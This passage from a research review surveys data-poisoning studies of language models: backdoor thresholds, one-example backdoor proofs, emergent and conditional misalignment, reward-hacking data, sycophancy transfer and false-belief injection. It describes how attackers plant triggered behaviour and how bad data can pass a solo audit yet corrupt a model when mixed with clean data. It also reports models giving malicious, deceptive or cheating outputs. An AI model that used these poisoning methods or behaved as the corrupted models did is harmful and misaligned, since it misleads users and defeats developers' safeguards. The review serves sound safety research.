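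0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

| Poisoned examples | Success, n = 1,000 | Success, n = 10,000 | Success, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

With 20 poisoned examples, a hundredfold increase in the data lowers success from 61% to 49%, while the poisoned share falls from 2% to 0.02%. Reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest data set and 34 in the largest. The number needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas fit about as well over this range, so this formula is a poor guide to much larger data sets. The fitted curve is smooth, with no jump at any number of poisoned examples.

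The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on more than the amount of clean data. In experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three data-set sizes. But at a data-set size of 1,000, changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, shifted that threshold from 20 to 90. Model size can matter too. In Lelle's classifier experiments, a reliable backdoor took about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 in one with 7 billion.

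Clean training after the last poisoned example weakens a backdoor. In the Pythia model, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly during further clean pre-training, at a pace that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour weaken a backdoor much faster. About 100 of them cut the success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo's language-switching backdoor to below 30%.

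This helps to explain why ordinary clean data dilutes a backdoor so little. As in Kearns and Li's two-input example, the only clean data that counts against the poison is data that bears on the planted behaviour. Ordinary web text doesn't contain the trigger at all, so a model can read billions of tokens of it without meeting a single example of what it should do when the trigger appears. (The Lethal Dose Conjecture doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the best possible defence.)

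### When one poisoned example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single example can plant a backdoor in some models. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the clean data, or at least its exact distribution. Here the attacker needs to know only the number of clean examples, the greatest length of any input vector, the training method and its settings, and a limit on the size of the model's outputs.

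For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places one example along it, labelled plus, at a distance r from the origin. Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss, where C sets how much fitting the data counts against keeping the weights small. At the minimum, leaving aside examples whose margin is exactly 1,

w = C × (the sum of label × input over all examples with a margin below 1).

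Suppose the poisoned example still had a margin below 1 after training. It would then be in this sum and would add Cr² to its own score. The clean examples could lower that score, but not by much. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any given input. If s is the largest cosine between the poisoned input and any clean one, and R is the greatest length of a clean input, each of the n clean examples can subtract at most CsRr. The poisoned example's score would therefore be at least

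C(r² − nsRr).

If r is large enough to make this at least 1, the supposition leads to a contradiction. So the trained model must give the poisoned example a score of at least 1, which means it responds to the random direction. Adding a large enough multiple of the poisoned input to any other input then makes the prediction plus.

With C = 1, R = 1 and s = 0.1, the poisoned input must have a length of just over 100 for 1,000 clean examples and just over 1,000 for 10,000. One poisoned example remains enough only because its length grows with the amount of clean data. A developer could block the attack in this proof by rejecting inputs longer than any clean one, but that might not block weaker attacks that also work in practice.

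If no clean input varies along the chosen direction, s is zero. The length then only has to exceed 1/√C, however many clean examples there are, and the model's predictions on clean inputs don't change. In this case only the count matters. But this result requires C to stay fixed as the data grows. Averaging the loss over the examples instead of summing it effectively divides C by the size of the data set, so r would have to grow with the square root of that size.

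None of this conflicts with the reachability thresholds for classifiers, because the attacker here will accept any weights that respond to the chosen direction.

The proof for neural networks needs stronger assumptions. The network must use ReLU units, which keep positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Its layers must be very wide, and training must leave the weights close to their random starting values. Peinemann and colleagues show that such layers change the lengths and angles of inputs in a predictable way, so a long enough poisoned input still affects its own score more than the clean data does. The required length again depends on the number of clean examples.

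Their networks also have no biases, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. If x is a clean input and p is the poisoned one, the score of x + 10p is therefore ten times the score of p + x/10. As the multiple of p grows, the x term in the second expression shrinks towards zero, and the score takes the sign the attacker wants, provided that the score doesn't change too abruptly near p. This step fails for a network with biases.

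In experiments on seven data sets, one poisoned example was enough to make the classifiers give the attacker's label to every test input containing the trigger. The poisoned example could be much shorter than the proof requires. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 clean photographs, the poisoned image was no longer than the longest clean one, but the pattern added at test time was about four times that length. Peinemann and colleagues don't consider whether a filter would catch the attack.

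### Does learning features remove the dilution?

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a possible mechanism for the near-constant count of poisoned examples in language models. Seddik and Seddik exactly solve a small model with one artificial neuron and two bell-shaped clusters of data, and calculate how strong a trigger must be for each fraction λ of poisoned data.

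If the neuron is purely linear, the trigger strength needed is proportional to λ^(−1/2), so cutting the poison to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. This matches the square-root rule for one poisoned example when training averages the loss. If the neuron can also respond to the square of a learned feature, the strength needed is proportional to λ^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In image tests, networks that learned their own features also needed weaker triggers than networks with frozen features at every dose.

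This reduces the effect of dilution but doesn't eliminate it. The data grew about 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest standard runs. To compensate, the trigger would have to become 4.7 times as strong in the linear model and 2.2 times as strong with a learned feature, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The calculation also assumes unlimited data, so it can measure dose only as a share. It can't explain why a fixed number of examples should be enough, though it may explain why extra clean data hurts an attack less than a linear model would suggest.

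### Tests of the count in 2026

Two studies from 2026 support a count threshold for some behaviours, but not the number 250. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. It found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The balance between poisoned and clean data determined whether the behaviour still depended on its trigger.

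Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour: getting a model that operates a computer to take a harmful action when a trigger is present. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then trained each model on clean data in several stages before testing it. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Each figure comes from a single training run.

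| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% (with a different trigger) |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the share explains these results well. With 50,000 documents, success was highest in the middle-sized model, which also had the middle poisoned share. Hu and colleagues attribute the irregular results in the largest model to chance differences between runs. That is plausible, because success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three runs at a higher dose.

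At that higher dose, 0.1% of the tokens, average success rose with model size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5% with one trigger and from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% with the other. All these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so both the count and the share were the same at every size. The comparison therefore shows the effect of model size but can't show whether the count or the share matters.

The failure of 250 documents is also weaker evidence against Souly and colleagues than it looks. The stated shares imply that Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens long, while Souly and colleagues' were 1,680. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents come closest to Souly and colleagues' 250 in total poisoned text, and two of those runs had very slight success. Hu and colleagues also tested after further clean training, which could have erased a backdoor learned in pre-training, while Souly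 and colleagues tested straight after pre-training. Souly and colleagues also said that more complex behaviours might need more data.

### Facts that a model learns only above a certain share

The clearest evidence that the share can matter comes from Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. Besides the 70-million-parameter models described earlier, they trained 410-million-parameter models on web text mixed with 1.28 million biographies. After 32 billion tokens, the models had memorised almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, but about 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when training lasted four times as long.

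They then used fewer biographies but kept their share at 20%, so each one appeared more often. The table combines the two experiments. The third and fourth columns follow from the sizes of the data sets, at about 100 tokens per biography.

| Biographies in the mixture | Their total share | Times each one came up | Tokens about each one, per billion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 20% | 50 | 156 | 0.4% |
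| 1.28 million, longer training | 20% | 200 | 156 | near 0% |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 75 | 234 | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 80 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 89 | 278 | 39.8% |
| 1.28 million | 40% | 100 | 313 | about 80% |

(Accuracy covers all 1.28 million biographies, including any left out of training, so 39.8% means that the model had learned about 70% of the facts it had been shown. Guessing scores 0.4%.)

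In these results, whether a model learned the biographies depended on how much of the training text concerned each one, with a threshold between 250 and 278 tokens per billion. The number of repetitions doesn't explain the results, since a model trained on each biography 200 times learned almost none of them, while another learned most of them after 89 repetitions. The biographies' total share of the text doesn't explain them either, since a 20% share failed with 800,000 biographies and worked with 720,000.

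Gu and colleagues also varied the batch size in smaller models. Doubling it doubles the number of times a biography appears in each training step but doesn't change its share of the tokens. The results hardly changed, so the share seems to matter more than the number of appearances per step.

### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by assuming that a fully trained model has a limited capacity M, proportional to its number of parameters. The best use of that capacity is whatever lowers the average loss most. A model trained only on biographies would fill its capacity with them, and the number it remembered would grow steadily with its size. In a mixture, the biographies compete for that capacity with everything the model could learn from web text.

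Suppose a fact comes up in a fraction f of the predictions the model makes in training. Using one bit of capacity to store part of that fact lowers the average loss by f.

The value of a bit used on web text depends on how much the model has already learned. Common patterns come first and save the most, and each further bit saves less. In practice, the loss on web text falls roughly as a power of model size,

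loss = c + A × M^(−α),

where c, A and α are constants. The saving from one more bit is the slope of this curve with its sign reversed, αA × M^(−α−1). (Strictly, one should multiply this by the web text's share of the mixture, which is close to 1 when facts make up a small part.) Storing the fact is worthwhile only if it saves more than the same bit would save on web text, so the threshold frequency is

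f = αA × M^(−(1+α)).

Below this frequency, the best possible model does not learn the fact, even with ample capacity to store it. A larger model has already learned the more valuable patterns in web text, so it has room for rarer facts. Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.283 from the loss on web text, so a model ten times as large should learn facts about 19 times as rare.

They tested the formula by mixing 10,000 biographies into the training data at widely varying frequencies and finding the rarest ones that each size of model still knew well. This threshold frequency fell with model size M as M^−1.152, reasonably close to the predicted M^−1.283. They also tested published models on real facts, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often each fact appears online. The popularity a fact needed for a model to know it reliably generally fell as model size increased, again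 roughly following a power law.

In this theory, the amount the model stores rises continuously at the threshold. If the frequency of every fact rises 10% above the threshold, the best model moves about 7% of its capacity from web text to facts. But if all the facts fit into that 7%, a small rise in frequency is enough for the model to go from storing none of them to storing all of them. This is consistent with the change from 800,000 to 720,000 biographies, which made each one 11% more frequent.

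The theory describes the best possible allocation of a model's capacity, not how training reaches it. Real training might miss that allocation, or need far more repetitions to reach it than any developer could practically run. Gu and colleagues cite other work suggesting that a frequency threshold could instead arise because models forget a rare fact between appearances.

### How both results could be right

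Neither Souly and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues compare their thresholds with the other group's. The comparison below is inferred from their published figures and is more speculative than either group's experimental results.

The number of times a model meets a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency times the amount of training data. At the threshold, the frequency is proportional to M^(−(1+α)). If the data grows in proportion to M, as in Souly and colleagues' standard runs, the threshold count is proportional to

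M × M^(−(1+α)) = M^(−α).

M grows by a factor of about 22 from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The threshold count falls to 42% of its starting value if α = 0.283, or to 63% if α = 0.152, as the measured exponent of 1.152 implies. The threshold share falls to about 2% or 3% of its starting value, respectively. So even if a model's capacity sets the threshold as a share, someone who trains larger models on proportionally more data will see the count change little compared with the share.

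The standard runs can't rule this out. They place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at both ends of the range, and a drop from 245 to 103 would fit. (A drop to 63% fits more easily, since the starting value could then be anywhere from about 160 to 250.)

The runs with half and double the data rule out a threshold frequency that depends only on model size as the full explanation. If it were, the number of poisoned documents needed at a fixed model size would grow in proportion to the data. At 600 million parameters, the largest run used four times as much data as the smallest. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few in the smallest run, more than 400 should have been needed in the largest, but 250 were enough.

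The size of the shares is also evidence against capacity being the obstacle. In the standard run at 600 million parameters, the attack failed even though 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0014% of the tokens, or 14,000 per billion. That is about 50 times the share that each biography needed in a smaller model.

Comparing tokens probably exaggerates the difference, because most of a poisoned document is filler or gibberish, and the link between the trigger and the gibberish appears only once in each document. The poison appeared 8.3 times per billion tokens, and each biography at the threshold appeared about 2.8 times. By this measure, the poison was still at about three times the biographies' threshold, and by the capacity formula the larger model should have needed even fewer appearances.

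This suggests that a model may also need some minimum number of exposures to learn a new behaviour, however common they are relative to other text. The number of exposures a backdoor needs would then be the larger of this minimum and the threshold frequency multiplied by the amount of training data.

If a backdoor had the same threshold frequency as a biography, a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens would need about 20 appearances to meet the capacity requirement, and a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens would need about 9. Both are far below the 100 documents that failed, so the minimum number of exposures would determine how many documents were needed at every size, and that number would look constant. The biographies would be limited by their frequency instead, since they had plenty of exposures.

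The minimum count can't be the same for every task. Models needed only about 90 repetitions to learn a biography when biographies made up a large enough share of the data, but 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to install a backdoor. This may be partly because a model that reads 720,000 biographies in the same style gets a lot of practice storing that kind of fact, whereas a backdoor is a single new rule unlike anything else in the data.

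Other differences between the tasks could also explain the conflict. The model has to reproduce five arbitrary details exactly for each biography, and hundreds of thousands of biographies can take up a noticeable part of its capacity. A gibberish backdoor takes up very little, and the model can output any nonsense. Each bit of capacity used for the backdoor may therefore reduce loss much more than a bit used for a biography, which would lower the backdoor's threshold frequency. In that case, the figures of 20 and 9 would be too high, and the share of poisoned data would matter even less for backdoors.

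### An experiment that would decide

If this account is right, a fixed number of poisoned documents should eventually stop working as clean data increases. For a model with 600 million parameters, that would happen between 60 and 150 billion tokens, again assuming the threshold from the biographies applies. Souly and colleagues stopped at 24 billion tokens for this size. Hu and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 100 billion, so longer runs are feasible.

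A decisive experiment would therefore keep the model size fixed and increase the clean data well beyond 150 billion tokens. One series of runs would keep the number of poisoned documents at 250, and another would keep their share constant. Each run would need to spread the poison evenly throughout training, because otherwise the backdoor would have more time to fade in longer runs. If 250 documents still implanted the backdoor in the longest runs, the count would determine whether the attack works over any realistic range. If they failed there but the constant share still worked, the attack would need a minimum share of poisoned data at that scale.

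The same runs could include a few invented biographies, each appearing as often as the poison. This would test whether the conflict comes from the type of content, because under the capacity theory a single rare fact should go unlearned just as a million equally rare ones do. Recording the probability the model gives to the planted response would keep a gradual weakening from looking like a sudden failure. Adding poison counts between 100 and 250 at each model size, at the lengths already tested, would show whether the threshold is constant or falls with size, as M^(−α) predicts.

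## Thresholds for changed beliefs and conduct in language models

Bad training data can change a language model's behaviour without any trigger. The model may start giving dangerous advice on subjects the data never covered, or get facts wrong that it used to get right. Published thresholds for these changes range from about 7.5% bad data to 75% or more. Much of that variation comes from the tests, which can show no effect after the model has begun to change.

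### Misalignment on standard tests

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad data it takes to cause this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, then asked each model 44 test questions.

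Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice answers were subtly wrong. For code, it appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure, and it was still mild. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower bound, since other poisoning attacks have changed models with much less.

Part of the gap between the two subjects may come from the questions. Ten of the 44 concern health, so a model that has learned only to give bad health advice can count as misaligned on those. This can't be the whole explanation, because when all the training answers were wrong, advice on subjects such as car maintenance caused about as much misalignment as health advice did. The grading model also counts an answer only if it is clearly malicious, illegal or unethical, so answers could get somewhat worse at lower doses without changing the score.

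Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested GPT-4o in 35 settings that varied by subject (four), type of error (obvious or subtle) and share of incorrect data (five). The next table shows the results for obvious errors, plus one column for subtle errors. The general questions are a standard test of misalignment and are unrelated to finance.

| Incorrect share | Dangerous finance answers | Dangerous health answers | Dangerous legal answers | Poor or dangerous code | Misaligned on general questions, finance model | The same, subtle errors |
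|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 51% | 51% | 37% | 29% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 72% | 71% | 87% | 49% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data dramatically degrades a model's performance in its own subject, but in their results section they call the effect of the same proportions insignificant. Their table supports the results section. At 25% incorrect data, dangerous answers were still at or near zero, and 5% of the code was poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o.

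One measure did fall sharply at low doses. The share of finance answers earning the top grade dropped from 89% before fine-tuning to 16% after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. Without a comparison model fine-tuned only on correct answers, we can't tell whether the errors or the fine-tuning itself caused the drop.

Ouyang and colleagues also report a clear threshold at 50% correct data, but they tested only five widely spaced doses, too few to locate one. The finance models' misalignment on general questions could have started anywhere between 50% and 75% incorrect data, and it could have jumped or risen gradually. Ouyang and colleagues also had each model always give its most probable answer, so a model with a one-in-ten chance of misbehaving on each question could still have scored zero.

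Their coding models scored zero on the general questions even when 90% of the data was incorrect. The health results would have been the best comparison with Wang and colleagues' 25% threshold, but the table that should show them repeats the finance figures exactly.

### Changes inside the model at smaller doses

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside the models. This tool separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, named the "toxic persona", is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the feature evidently helps cause the behaviour.

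This feature became substantially more active at 5% incorrect data, for both code and health, while the misalignment score was still zero. That doesn't prove the models trained on 5% incorrect data would have misbehaved in another test. But the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same misalignment test but was more deceptive, so in that case, at least, the feature reflected a real change that the test had missed.

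*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tested more closely spaced doses on a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters. The fine-tuning data mixed harmless medical advice with harmful medical advice, which made up 1%, 2%, 5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the total. A score based on the model's internal states separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly at every dose, including 1%. Harmful answers appeared only at 7.5% and above, even though Parekh used a method that exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original.

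The output test had only 30 prompts. The harm rate was 13.3% (four harmful answers) at doses of 7.5% and 10%, and 26.7% (eight) at 15% and 20%. A model with a 5% chance of answering each prompt harmfully would give no harmful answers about a fifth of the time, and one with a 2% chance would give none more than half the time. The true harm rate may therefore have risen gradually from a low level, and 7.5% may only be the first dose at which this test could detect it. The prompts were also medical, so the results are evidence about the narrow behaviour in the training data, not about a broad change in conduct.

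The internal score detects contamination well, but it is a poor measure of how the harm grows with dose. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.3 standard deviations at a dose of 1%, 3.0 at 10% and 3.7 at 20%.

### When the threshold belongs to the test

A model can also misbehave readily in situations that the standard questions don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They then asked the models eight standard questions about unrelated matters, and versions of those questions that mentioned fish or the sea.

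With 20% harmful recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness was unchanged. On three of the sea-related versions of those questions, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. These rates rose with the share of harmful recipes. Dubiński and colleagues report no misalignment on the standard questions at any of the three shares tested, but their detailed results include some for GPT-4.1 at 30%.

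In this dataset, every fish recipe is harmful and every other recipe is safe. A model can fit both kinds of recipe by learning to behave badly only when fish or the sea comes up, and a test that never mentions them will miss this. GPT-4o's threshold was above 30% on the standard questions but 20% or below on the sea-related ones.

The difference was much larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The researchers then repeated the questions with instructions to format the answer like code.

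| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, nearly all the effect was present at 20%, and Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment in models trained on only 5% insecure code. On the standard test, the threshold seems to be above 90%, while on the code-like test the effect rises steeply at low doses and then nearly levels off.

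Averaging over the questions also hid some irregular curves. Misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain dose on some questions, and on others it peaked at an intermediate dose and then fell. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain this, because Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap.

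The choice of test also affects apparent recovery. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. Its misalignment score was 0.1% after 35 training steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. They give the number of examples needed as 120 in one part of the paper and 200 in another, while 35 steps of four make 140, but all three numbers are small.

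Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar GPT-4o model on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The model then looked aligned on the standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-like format, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. The original GPT-4o gave none. The further training had removed most, but not all, of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found, on a broader set of tests, that some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

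### When diluting bad data strengthens it

In an extreme version of those irregular curves, a model trained entirely on bad data misbehaves less than one trained on a mixture of bad and clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on answers that cheat the stated grading criteria. Each came with an instruction to cheat, a technique meant to stop the model from misbehaving when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction.

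Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were bad, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the special instruction, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% were bad, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction it was 4.5%, close to the original level. (These figures come from the point in each run where misalignment under the special instruction was highest.)

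Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains both the task and the special instruction, either one could predict the bad behaviour. Training then links it mostly to the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the behaviour hardly appears in other conversations. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the instruction as the only explanation.

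In the regression model, the strength of the learned behaviour when the instruction is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n)),

where p is the number of bad examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the instruction. (The formula assumes that the clean tasks match the bad ones closely.) With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, a training set of 30,000 examples gives these results:

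| Share of bad examples | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

The second term stays large when there are too few bad examples, and the third stays large when there are too few clean ones. Clarke and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a harmless experiment with 30,000 examples, in which a model learned to reply in German to prompts containing a certain name. The success rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of it was poisoned. Extra training doesn't explain the effect of the clean data, because in a related test, a model trained only on the poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German.

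For clean data to increase misalignment, it has to resemble the bad data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples in the cheating experiment with mathematics problems, misalignment was 6.0%, no higher than with bad data alone. With general instructions, it was 9.7%. A developer could therefore train a model on a suspicious batch alone, conclude that the batch is harmless, and then cause misalignment by mixing it with clean data of the same kind.

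### How many bad examples, and which ones

All these experiments vary the share of bad data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) instead varied the number of bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on a set of 5,900 examples of bad career advice and on subsets of it, with no good advice mixed in. Models trained on the full set gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the set (295 examples) produced slightly more misaligned answers, while training on 1% (59 examples) had little effect.

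Wang and colleagues' mixtures with 5% incorrect data also contained about 300 bad examples, but alongside 5,700 correct ones, and the models trained on them scored zero. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, subjects and graders, but it suggests that correct answers counteract bad ones. Ordinary clean text does little to weaken a backdoor, whereas good advice trains the model to answer the same kind of question that the bad advice gets wrong.

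Paulo and colleagues also found that some bad examples matter much more than others. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the weight changes it causes with those that make misaligned answers more likely. Training on one selection of 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, and training on another gave up to 60%. When they repeated examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1% had almost none. Training on 59 examples therefore failed partly because there was too little of it. The most influential examples may also differ between models, since rankings from one model worked less well on others.

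Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report a "sharp phase transition" at about 250 examples. They first made one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, sycophantic, so that it agreed with users' false statements. They then fine-tuned other copies on lists of numbers that the sycophantic copy had generated. Copies trained on 250 lists were sycophantic about 94% of the time, and larger sets made little difference.

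But Vir and Bhatnagar tested only two doses below 500 examples, 100 and 250, so the curve could have risen steadily between those doses. They define the breaking point as the smallest tested number of examples at which sycophancy exceeds the original model's by 5%, so it is always one of the doses they chose.

### Different models and different stages of training

A threshold measured in one model may not hold in another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code and finds that larger ones generally became more misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, changed most, while models with 4 and 8 billion barely changed. The paper attributes this to a minimum capacity that a model needs to develop emergent misalignment. Any such minimum must depend on the data, because fine-tuning on bad advice misaligned every model that Paulo and colleagues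 tested, including some with about 1 billion parameters. The correlation with size also comes mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and one 20-billion-parameter model became slightly less misaligned.

Newer models may be harder to corrupt. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, though the trend was not consistent across the rest. All eight also became less coherent after fine-tuning, so some of the measured misalignment could be lost ability, since a confused answer can get a bad grade even if the model's disposition hasn't changed. Most of the detailed dose studies used GPT-4o, and their thresholds may well be wrong for current models.

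The same share of bad data can also go with quite different levels of misalignment at different points in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed a model for which 1% of the pre-training data was documents about misaligned AI. The share was the same in the next stage of training, yet misalignment fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, which the researchers hadn't expected. They also found that data introduced later in training changed the model's behaviour more.

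Some of the abrupt changes reported in this field occur over the course of training, rather than as the amount of poisoned data increases. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned the internal directions associated with misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

### False beliefs

Experiments on factual beliefs show the difference between dose and training time. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models on passages about 52 facts, such as the capital of France. In different runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the passages gave a plausible wrong answer, and the rest stated the fact correctly. The table shows how often models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer afterwards. The last column shows how strongly the final layers of one model favoured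 the right answer on average, with negative numbers favouring the wrong one.

| Share of false passages | Wrong answers given | Average preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | −7.3 |

Both measures change steadily with dose and show no jump, though four data points could miss one. (Churina and colleagues' abstract gives a figure of over 55% for doses from 50% to 100%, but their results show that only the two highest doses reached it.) A further 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version, a share that changed little with dose. The false passages mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and didn't make the models less certain.

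The change was much more sudden over the course of training. The proportion of facts on which a model preferred the wrong answer stayed level for long stretches and then rose quickly. Under full poisoning, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. At four passages per step, the model had seen around 77 false passages about each fact by then, if they were evenly spread across the facts. Churina and colleagues put the total text seen by that point at about 100,000 tokens, although the step size in their appendix implies about a million.

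Some of this suddenness comes from the scoring, because the tests record only which answer the model gives a higher probability. The rapid rise across many facts is better evidence of a real transition than any single flip, because the curve would have risen gradually if the probabilities had shifted gradually and the answers had flipped at different times.

The 10% dose left most of the 52 facts intact, but scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply at this and every other dose that Churina and colleagues tested. Continued training without false passages lowered the scores only modestly.

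*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that poor-quality text also has a gradual effect as its share of the training data grows. In continued pre-training on social-media posts, raising the share of junk posts from 0% to 100% lowered scores on a science reasoning test from 72.1 to 57.2 and on a test with long passages from 83.7 to 52.3. Models trained on one kind of junk also developed what the researchers call dark personality traits.

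Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp threshold in the share of the data in their experiments with invented biographies. They found similar thresholds when models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line between two points. One likely reason for the difference is how often each fact comes up. Churina and colleagues trained only on their 52 facts, so even at a 10% dose, the false version of each fact took up nearly 2 million tokens per billion, thousands of times the threshold for a biography. On the open web, a false claim about an obscure subject could easily be too rare for a model to learn. In that range, a small increase in its frequency might have an abrupt effect that Churina and colleagues' experiments could not have detected.
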